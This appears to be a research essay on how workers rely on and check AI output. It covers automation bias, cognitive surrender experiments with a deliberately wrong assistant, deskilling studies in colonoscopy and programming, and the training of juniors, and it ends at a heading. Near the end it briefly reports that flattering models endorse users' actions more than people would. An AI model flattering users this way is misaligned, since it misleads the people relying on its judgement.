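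By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since one employee can run several agents at once, but the ratio explains why Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports some of their measurements. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Among technical staff who manage nobody, the increase was still 16%. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

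This resembles the bottlenecks that Gans and Goldfarb describe. Employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, and software engineers submitted five times as many code changes as six months before. Code changes are an unreliable measure, for the same reasons as pull requests, but demand for people who can direct and check the work has clearly risen at Anthropic. Juniors who could do this would be in demand too, but the company seems to doubt that many can.

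Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and the way Anthropic had framed it. It also notes that the company could list its shares as early as November, and a firm about to sell shares benefits from evidence that its product transforms a workplace. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had noted the same interest in covering an earlier report. The hiring figures are probably right, since staff and regulators could contradict them, and a company worried about public opinion would be unlikely to invent a fall in junior hiring. There is more reason to doubt that AI caused the fall and that Anthropic is an early indicator for other employers. Most firms do not triple in a year, and few of their employees would use a new model for harder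 problems on the day it appears.

Some other firms may still come to resemble it in one respect, because employees who cannot read half of what their agents write have to decide what to leave unread.

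## Do people check what AI gives them?

Most knowledge workers receive far less AI output than Anthropic's employees do, but they face a smaller version of the same choice about what to read. They can accept each draft or answer, or spend time checking whether it is right. Complementary performance depends on this choice, because someone who accepts every answer scores exactly what the AI would have scored alone.

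### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental effort a task demands. For example, an accountant might have an AI system copy the totals from 200 invoices into a spreadsheet, then compare the sum with the bank statement herself. She still decides what the figures are for and would notice if the sum did not match.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and it leads to two kinds of error. Suppose a bank employee reviews payments with software that flags suspicious ones. She makes an error of omission if she lets an odd transfer through because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission if she blocks an ordinary transfer because the software flagged it, even though the customer's file explains the transfer.

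Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term cognitive surrender for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Suppose a purchasing manager asks a chatbot which of two suppliers to choose and puts its answer in her report. When her director asks why, she gives the chatbot's reasons as though she had weighed them herself. Unlike someone who uses AI within her own reasoning, the manager did no reasoning about the suppliers, and she may not have noticed. Shaw and Nave regard automation bias as narrower, because it concerns particular errors, whereas surrender is a general habit of dependence. On their definition, the manager has surrendered even if the chatbot picked the better supplier.

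This makes surrender harder to observe than automation bias, which at least produces visible mistakes. Psychologists studied those mistakes in people using automated aids long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They also concluded that complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, arises when other tasks compete for people's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The aids in those studies were much simpler than a language model, which supplies an answer and an argument for it. But a worker who supervises several AI agents while answering her e-mail is in the situation they associated with complacency.

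### An assistant that was wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave tested whether people check AI's answers by making some of them wrong in three preregistered experiments. They adapted the questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

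Participants answered seven such questions, and some of them had a chat window with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants could choose whether to consult it, and they typed in their own answers.

The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without the AI assistant. The rest consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. People without the assistant answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include questions on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult the assistant, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

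The 79.8% exaggerates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own. People without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but people had consulted the assistant on only 53% of those questions. If the wrong advice had no effect when people didn't consult the assistant, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did, which is still a large effect for puzzles that anyone can check by hand.

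Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of the increase was justified, since people with the assistant got about 51% of answers right across both kinds of question, compared with 46% for people without it. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant.

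The average of 51% is also about what the assistant would have scored alone, since it was right on roughly half the questions. The assistant therefore improved people's scores, but people working with it did almost no better than it would have done alone. If participants had accepted every correct answer from the assistant and answered the other questions as well as people without AI did, they would have scored about 73%.

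### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the assistant on every question but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, 450 people had the same access without a time limit. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. In the table, the second experiment's figures with AI cover only people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

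| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | Correct AI | Wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column, but hurried people who used a correct assistant still did much better than unhurried people without one. The time limit made it harder for people to find the right answer after rejecting the assistant's wrong one, but it did not make them consult the assistant or follow its wrong answers more often. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, those under time pressure reached the correct answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less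 often than those who were not under time pressure.

Payment and feedback made people more careful. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. But payment and feedback raised scores even more on the question without AI, so wrong advice still lowered scores by about 19 points. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the paid group scored 63.3% with the assistant and 64.2% without it, so an assistant that was right half the time didn't help them. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results don't show which one made people more careful. Few office jobs give immediate feedback on every decision, so an employer who offered only a bonus might see a smaller effect.

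Shaw and Nave's data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who enjoyed thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

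These labels describe how people thought, but they are based on what people answered. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle for two minutes, wrongly arrived at ten cents and then saw the assistant agree would be labelled as having surrendered, even though the mistake came from her own reasoning. The experiments clearly show that wrong advice misleads people, but they are weaker evidence that those people stopped thinking.

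### Would the same thing happen at work?

Nobody told the participants that the assistant would be wrong half the time. If they expected it to be as reliable as ChatGPT normally is on short puzzles, it was reasonable to follow it. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave accepts that deferring can be rational where AI is more accurate than people. The third experiment partly answers this objection, since people who received feedback could find out that the assistant was unreliable, yet they still followed its wrong answers more often than not. But they had only seven questions in which to learn this, and someone who used the same tool every day would have longer.

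Current models would also make far fewer mistakes on such puzzles, so the experiments greatly overstate how often an assistant would mislead people. Based on the first experiment's figures, access would have raised average accuracy if the assistant had been right more than about 36% of the time and people had kept using it in the same way. But people have less reason to check a more reliable assistant, so they might catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Shaw and Nave did not set out to compare different error rates, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.

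Puzzles also differ from paid work. A professional has a reputation to protect, and she often knows something about the client or the firm that would make a wrong answer look odd, but she usually cannot check a market forecast as quickly as the answer to a puzzle. The Boston Consulting Group consultants whom GPT-4 misled were doing realistic work with bonuses at stake, so these mistakes are not confined to puzzles. It is much less certain how often professionals make them in ordinary work, and researchers have mostly had to ask the workers themselves.

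### Workers' accounts of their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. Each described up to three real tasks and reported whether they had thought critically while doing each one. They said they had in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

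The respondents mostly understood critical thinking as making sure the work was good enough. In their written answers, 125 described testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether a program ran or a text met a client's requirements. Another 114 compared its claims with outside sources, and 77 relied on their own sense of quality, for instance in judging whether a suggestion was realistic for a care home with a small budget. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI had cited. One respondent had asked the AI for companies with a particular vacancy, then found no such job on their websites. These figures show how many people mentioned each method, not how often they used it.

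People reported thinking less critically when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more critically when they were more confident in their own. This agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding about trust. However, people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little checking, so the survey cannot show that trust made them careless. Their reasons for not thinking critically included lack of time, a belief that checking was not part of their job, and not knowing the subject well enough to improve the answer. The last is the hardest to fix, because a worker who turns to AI for something she doesn't know is also badly placed to judge the result.

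Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking, such as revising a request or looking something up, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. That makes the answers more reliable, but respondents still can't report whether their checks would have caught a mistake. Those who had surrendered, in Shaw and Nave's sense, might sincerely report the chatbot's thinking as their own. The survey also opened with examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which may have led some people to remember doing more of it than they had.

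People's ratings of their own critical thinking can be misleading. Kewenig and colleagues note that in an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee, these ratings hardly differed between groups whose measured performance differed a great deal.

Finished documents, such as the largely unedited outputs in Epoch AI's survey, are no better as evidence, because they look the same whether or not the worker read them carefully. Researchers have to look at how the worker produced them.

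### Measuring reliance by watching people work

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded developers' screens, clicks and keystrokes. They used a language model to turn each recording into a list of steps, such as writing a function or testing a button. For every step that involved AI, a model then estimated the steps that an average person would have needed to do the same thing by hand. The score is the share of steps that AI saved:

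offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Here n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI. Suppose a developer takes 60 steps, five of them with AI, and those five replace 45 manual steps. Without AI she would have taken 55 + 45 = 100 steps, so her score is (100 − 60) ÷ 100 = 0.4.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers assumed that people rely on AI more when they are short of time, as many earlier studies had found, so a good measure should give the hurried group a higher score. The hurried group did score higher, at 0.451 compared with 0.308. Simpler measures could not reliably separate the groups. AI wrote 15% of the hurried group's final code and 5% of the other group's, but the difference could be due to chance.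 The developers' own ratings of their mental effort were almost identical in the two groups.

The two groups used AI in about the same number of steps, 17 and 18 on average, but the hurried developers delegated more with each request. They reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% in the other group, and rejected it less often.

The score depends on a model's guess about how a developer would have worked without AI, because nobody can observe that. People judged over 85% of a sample of these guesses plausible, though a middling rating was enough to count. The assumption behind the test also doesn't always hold. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not lead people to consult the assistant more, perhaps because 30 seconds was too short to ask.

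The score's main limitation is that it measures how much work people handed to AI, not whether they checked it. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore also asked the 40 developers ten questions about how their finished programs worked. Developers who handed over more work tended to give slightly worse answers, but the correlation was only −0.145. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 developers who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their programs well. This second figure deserves little weight, because the researchers chose whom to exclude by looking at the results. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it through a long exchange. People can evidently rely heavily on AI and still understand the result when they use it to learn.

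### Why AI feels faster than it is

People seem to forget to count the time that checking takes. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 401 people predicted how long they would need for short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article, with and without AI. Another 836 did the tasks, some with GPT-4o and some without. The predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but people underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI by nearly a minute. They expected AI to save them more than a minute per task, and overall it saved no time. They expected much smaller savings from the help of a highly intelligent person.

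The model took only about three seconds to respond, so people spent nearly all their time writing the request and dealing with the answer. On one logic problem, they expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it than without it. They had to work out what GPT-4o's long, abstract explanation meant.

Yet people rated the tasks 0.6 points less demanding with AI on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. That would also explain why METR's developers, who took longer with AI, still believed it had made them faster. This could seriously affect checking, because a worker who thinks she has saved an hour may feel no need to find out whether she has.

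Many participants put little thought into their exchanges with AI. More than 70% of the interactions were a single request, and participants copied 18.5% of their requests from the instructions. Copying made the work feel easier but not significantly faster. Others did the thinking themselves and used AI to confirm an answer or suggest further examples.

All the tasks took less than five minutes, so the lack of any overall time saving is weak evidence about a report that takes a week. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The researchers discarded wrong and careless answers before comparing times, which is sensible for a study of speed but means the results cannot show how many errors people accepted.

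### Making people think first

If people accept AI answers unchecked because the software makes that easy, designers can make it harder. In a 2021 experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made people wait before seeing the AI's answer, or interact with it. These measures reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers more than explanations did.

Kewenig and colleagues tried something similar with a more recent model, GPT-5.3, in their October 2026 experiment. Participants wrote better briefs when the interface made them plan first. After the user's first request, the software asked what message she wanted to convey, who would read it and what the reader should do next. It then offered choices about how to analyse the problem and structure the document before writing a draft.

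The people who had to plan spent 28 minutes on their first brief, compared with 16 minutes for the others. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary interface, and both groups took about 11 minutes. The people who had planned their first brief wrote clearer requests for the second, scoring 14.4 out of 39 for stating goals and dividing up the task, compared with 11.1 for the others. Their briefs were better by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. A language model did the main grading, and it agreed only moderately with human graders, who found a larger improvement in the sample they graded.

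Three days later, the researchers asked participants what the briefs they had written with AI were about. Among those who replied, 65% of the planners remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants replied, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Kewenig and colleagues studied what people do before AI writes something, not what they do with the result. They did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so they cannot tell whether the planners would have caught more of them. A person who has decided what a brief should argue can compare the draft with that argument, which ought to help, but the comparison would not reveal an invented figure.

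Planning once did not make it a habit for everyone. On the second brief, which offered a bonus for the best work, 37% of the people who had planned their first brief half an hour earlier pasted the task description into the chat as their request, compared with 44% of those who had never used the planning steps.

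## Does relying on AI wear down the skill needed to judge it?

The experiments on checking followed people for a few days at most, but workers use AI for years, and their ability to check it could change in that time. The worry is that someone who delegates a task practises it less, becomes a worse judge of the AI's output, trusts herself less, and so delegates more.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first stated this worry clearly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who supervise automatic machinery in industrial plants. These operators have to step in when the machinery fails, which takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but operators who only watch get little practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automatic plants had learned to do the work by hand, and she did not expect later ones to be as skilled.

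An operator who once ran a plant by hand can lose that skill, while her successor may never acquire it. Both count as deskilling, but they require different evidence. To detect a loss, researchers have to test experienced people without the machine before and after a period of using it. To detect a failure to learn, they have to compare beginners who learned with the machine and those who learned without it.

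Either problem would leave a person with less to add to an AI's work. The tax adviser who scored 75 alone had to settle more than 65% of her disagreements with the AI correctly to beat its score of 85. If a few years of delegating reduced her score to 65, and her mistakes were still unrelated to the AI's, only the AI would be right on about 30 questions and only she would be right on about 10. She would then have to settle more than 75% of those disagreements correctly, with less knowledge to base her judgement on.

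### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres used the software on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

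Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also notes that they did not make clear how every patient in the later group came to be examined without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning,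 adds that the seasons or a change in the mix of patients could explain a difference between two three-month periods. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on the days without AI because they had got used to software that pointed things out. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years, and Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but doctors can probably recover a habit of attention faster than they can relearn a skill.

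*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
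|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older, and older people have more polyps. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for such differences, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

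The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth were between 11% and 47% lower after the AI was introduced. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds were between 24% lower and 12% higher. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both studies, though they measured slightly different things. The software also had no measurable effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

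There is little evidence on whether such software teaches beginners anything that lasts. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools randomised trials in which beginners detected more adenomas with the software on, but none of the trials tested them later without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked at later performance and found that doctors trained with AI did better than those trained conventionally. They compared only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the result.

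In all these studies, the software helped doctors notice growths, but the doctors still handled the camera and decided what to remove. A language model can take over a whole task, which leaves its user with even less practice.

### Programmers who skipped the learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether beginners learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had been told about in advance.

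The engineers who used AI scored 50% on the quiz, and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is a skill people need to check code written by AI. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, suggests that the engineers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them.

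Results varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the engineers who had AI by how they used it.

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
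| Let it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve engineers who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The twelve who mostly asked for code or corrections averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The quiz also came only minutes after the task, so it measured what people had understood, not what they would remember a month later.

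A larger experiment found no such loss of understanding. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks beyond the apprentices' training, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, and those who used it understood the tasks no less well immediately afterwards. Final-year apprentices may know enough to follow what the AI has done, whereas the engineers were new to Trio. But understanding a task just completed with AI is easier than doing the next one alone, so the result is better evidence that AI widens the range of tasks apprentices can do than that it teaches them.

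### Answers and explanations

If the way people use AI determines how much they learn, changing the way they use it should change how much they learn. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling*. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group also practised without AI, while the rest had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked.

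Some of the people with the assistant received feedback after every problem. It described how much of the work they had handed over, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to watch for in the next problem, but it did not include advice to use the AI less. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both.

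People who received feedback asked for the complete answer to about 12% of the problems, compared with about 16% for the other people with AI, and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60%. The points reduced how often people used the assistant at all, but those who earned them did no better on the test. The feedback results are promising but fragile, because Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted, and both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a test that allowed for either direction. The people who received feedback also did only about as well as those who had practised without AI (65%), so the feedback at best prevented a loss.

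Access to the assistant alone did little harm in this experiment. People who had it without feedback or points scored 62%, and the difference from the group without AI could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because people had to ask for the answer, and most never did. They contrast this with an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT. Those students did better than their classmates during practice but worse in the later exam.

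Whether people ask AI for answers or explanations accounts for most of these results, but not for the customer-support agents who kept part of their speed when their AI tool went down. That tool supplied finished replies, but the agents still had to read each customer's problem and decide whether the suggested reply fitted it. They saw at once how the customer reacted, and because they handled similar complaints all day, they saw many good replies to the same kind of problem. People probably learn from an AI's answers when they have to compare them with a problem they have thought about themselves, and someone who pastes code into a file can skip that step.

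### Does a weaker worker delegate more?

The loop is complete only if people whose skill has declined then delegate more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing this, with three surveys of students and staff at a German university over about six months. The share of respondents who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52% to 74%, while the share who felt able to solve such problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%. The share who felt able to check whether a solution was correct rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

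These figures fit the pattern the loop predicts, but they are very weak evidence for it. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and people joined and left between them. The researchers had no comparison group and ran no significance tests. The final 68.1% is about 15 people out of 22, so four more positive answers would have erased the fall. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last, and they may be less confident than staff.

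All the figures on checking are also self-ratings. Someone who has discovered that ChatGPT's mistakes are hard to spot will report less confidence in her checking, though she is probably a better judge of its answers than before.

Maier and colleagues have firmer evidence on this step, though only within one session. People who were less confident that they could do the task without AI asked for complete answers more often. Those who asked for the complete answer to one problem also tended to ask for the next. They did so about 70% of the time without feedback, and the feedback reduced this to 56%. People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, even after the researchers allowed for their confidence. Some of them may have been worse at fractions from the start, in which case their weak skills led them to delegate and AI did not cause the weakness.

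At work, people may follow a rule that breaks the loop between declining skill and growing reliance on AI. Engineers at Anthropic told the company's researchers in 2025 that they mostly gave Claude tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check. An engineer who followed this rule would delegate less as her ability to check declined. But she would first have to notice the decline, and the developers in METR's study did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Many of the Anthropic engineers also said that they had started with simple tasks and moved to harder ones as their trust grew. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the research, which included a survey of 132 engineers and 53 interviews, also found that they worried about losing skills.

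### Where would the senior people come from?

A firm can lose the ability to judge AI's work even if none of its staff loses a skill, because experienced people retire and must be replaced. Firms have mostly trained those replacements through junior work, but employers in occupations exposed to AI have been recruiting fewer young people. In the commentary *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes AI as having cut the subsidy that paid for this training.

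Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year and her drafts are worth $50,000 to it. Her drafts subsidise her training, which costs the firm a net $10,000 a year plus some of her seniors' time. If an AI system can produce the same drafts for $2,000, hers are worth only $2,000, and the net cost of training her rises to $58,000. The firm may still want an experienced analyst in eight years, but by then she may have left for a competitor that paid nothing to train her. Each firm saves money by hiring people others have trained, but if every firm does this, there will soon be too few trained people to hire.

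The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession recruits 100 juniors a year, and after eight years half become senior, replacing the 50 seniors who retire each year. If firms cut recruitment to 60, the number of seniors stays the same for eight years. After that, only 30 people a year become senior to replace the 50 who retire. A profession with plenty of experienced staff in 2026 could therefore already be heading for a shortage, and firms could not fix it quickly once it arrived.

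This argument assumes that firms will still need as many senior people in eight years, but AI may do some of the judging too by then. It also assumes that junior work is a good way to learn judgement. Some of it surely is. Shen and Tamkin's engineers seem to have learned from fixing their own mistakes. But nobody designed years of routine drafting to teach judgement, and better training might take less time.

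Venables (2026), in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, argues that firms are changing from pyramids, with many juniors at the bottom, into diamonds with a wide middle. Venables says the people in the middle carry a heavier mental load, and they would presumably also have to teach the few juniors who remain. Venables recommends that firms change how they develop their staff and build coaching into their AI tools, so that juniors acquire judgement without years of low-level work.

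### Trying to keep the skill

These are recommendations, and the evidence that might support them comes mostly from schools and online experiments, not from firms. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offer something close to a coaching tool, in the form of learning modes that ask guiding questions instead of simply answering. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, a version of the assistant that gave hints and withheld solutions prevented the loss in exam scores, though it did not raise them above those of students without AI. Maier and colleagues point out that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners. They also note that people can get round the restriction by opening an ordinary chatbot, and a junior employee with a deadline has a strong reason to do so.

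Rationing AI may not help either. The points in the fractions experiment made people use the assistant less without improving their test scores, although points are a weaker incentive than a salary. If Shen and Tamkin's small groups are any guide, encouraging juniors to ask the AI about concepts would take little extra time. The engineers who did so took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who let the AI write everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%.

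Whatever a firm tries, it will not know whether its staff are losing skill unless it tests them without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose doing this at regular intervals and calculating a rate of drift:

drift = (later score without AI − earlier score without AI) ÷ time between the tests

If the tax adviser's score fell from 75 to 65 over four years, her drift would be −2.5 points a year. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation. In their basic model, a person working with AI never outperformed the better of the two alone, even with skill loss set to zero. Pairs did better only after the researchers added a term that let the person's remaining skill contribute to the result. That follows from how they built the model, but it is a fair warning that keeping reviewers skilled achieves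 little if they lack the time or authority to change the AI's output.

A test of unaided work also measures the wrong skill if the employee's job is now to review. Nearly all the evidence on deskilling concerns how well people do a task themselves, but someone might become slower at writing contracts and still be good at spotting a bad one. Shaw and Nave's method of planting mistakes would measure reviewing directly. A firm could give its reviewers the same mixture of sound and faulty AI drafts every year and count the faults they catch.

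## Is it reasonable to rely on judgement one cannot check?

Planting faults in AI drafts would tell a firm how many its reviewers catch. Many people who use AI have no reviewer, and they ask it about subjects they don't know well enough to judge the answer. The argument that they are wrong to rely on it goes like this:

1. Delegating a judgement is reasonable only if one has some way of telling good work from bad.
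2. Many people have no such way for the work they give to AI.
3. They therefore approve that work without judging it.
4. Relying on it is therefore unreasonable, even when the answer happens to be right.

Many people do seem to rely on judgement they cannot check, including the workers who told Lee and colleagues that they knew too little to improve an AI's answer. Evidence that people rarely check is more common but proves less, because the argument concerns people who could not judge the answer if they tried. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, click a link to verify it. But someone who wants a shop's opening hours loses little if the summary is wrong, and she could click if it mattered.

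### Relying on doctors and engineers

Most people can't check a doctor's diagnosis or an engineer's calculations for a bridge, but we don't usually think them foolish for relying on either. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such reliance is rational. A layperson may be unable to do the research behind an expert's view, or to assess or even understand the evidence, and still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig believed in relativity although he had struggled with first-year calculus. He argues that insisting on working everything out for himself would have left him with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

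Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

If Hardwig is right, the first step of the argument is too strong. A person who delegates doesn't need to be able to judge the work if she can judge the worker. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives two examples. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical claim, you have more reason to believe him if he is a mathematics professor than if he is a nine-year-old child. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. You can judge the speaker in these cases without knowing any mathematics or seeing the traffic.

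The comparison with doctors therefore supports relying on AI only where people have this kind of evidence about it. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith, and that rational deference becomes impossible if she has no way to find out who the experts are. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, suggests five questions that a non-expert can ask:

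- Do the arguments make sense to me?
- How believable does each expert seem?
- What do most other experts think?
- Does the expert have a bias, or something to gain?
- How often has the expert been right before?

The first two questions work badly for language models, which can produce as clear an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one, as in the experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

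Interests are a concern too, because although a chatbot has no career to protect, the company that sells it wants people to keep using it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research that flattering models endorse what users do more often than other people would, and that users prefer such models. That leaves track records and the number of sources that agree.

### Track records

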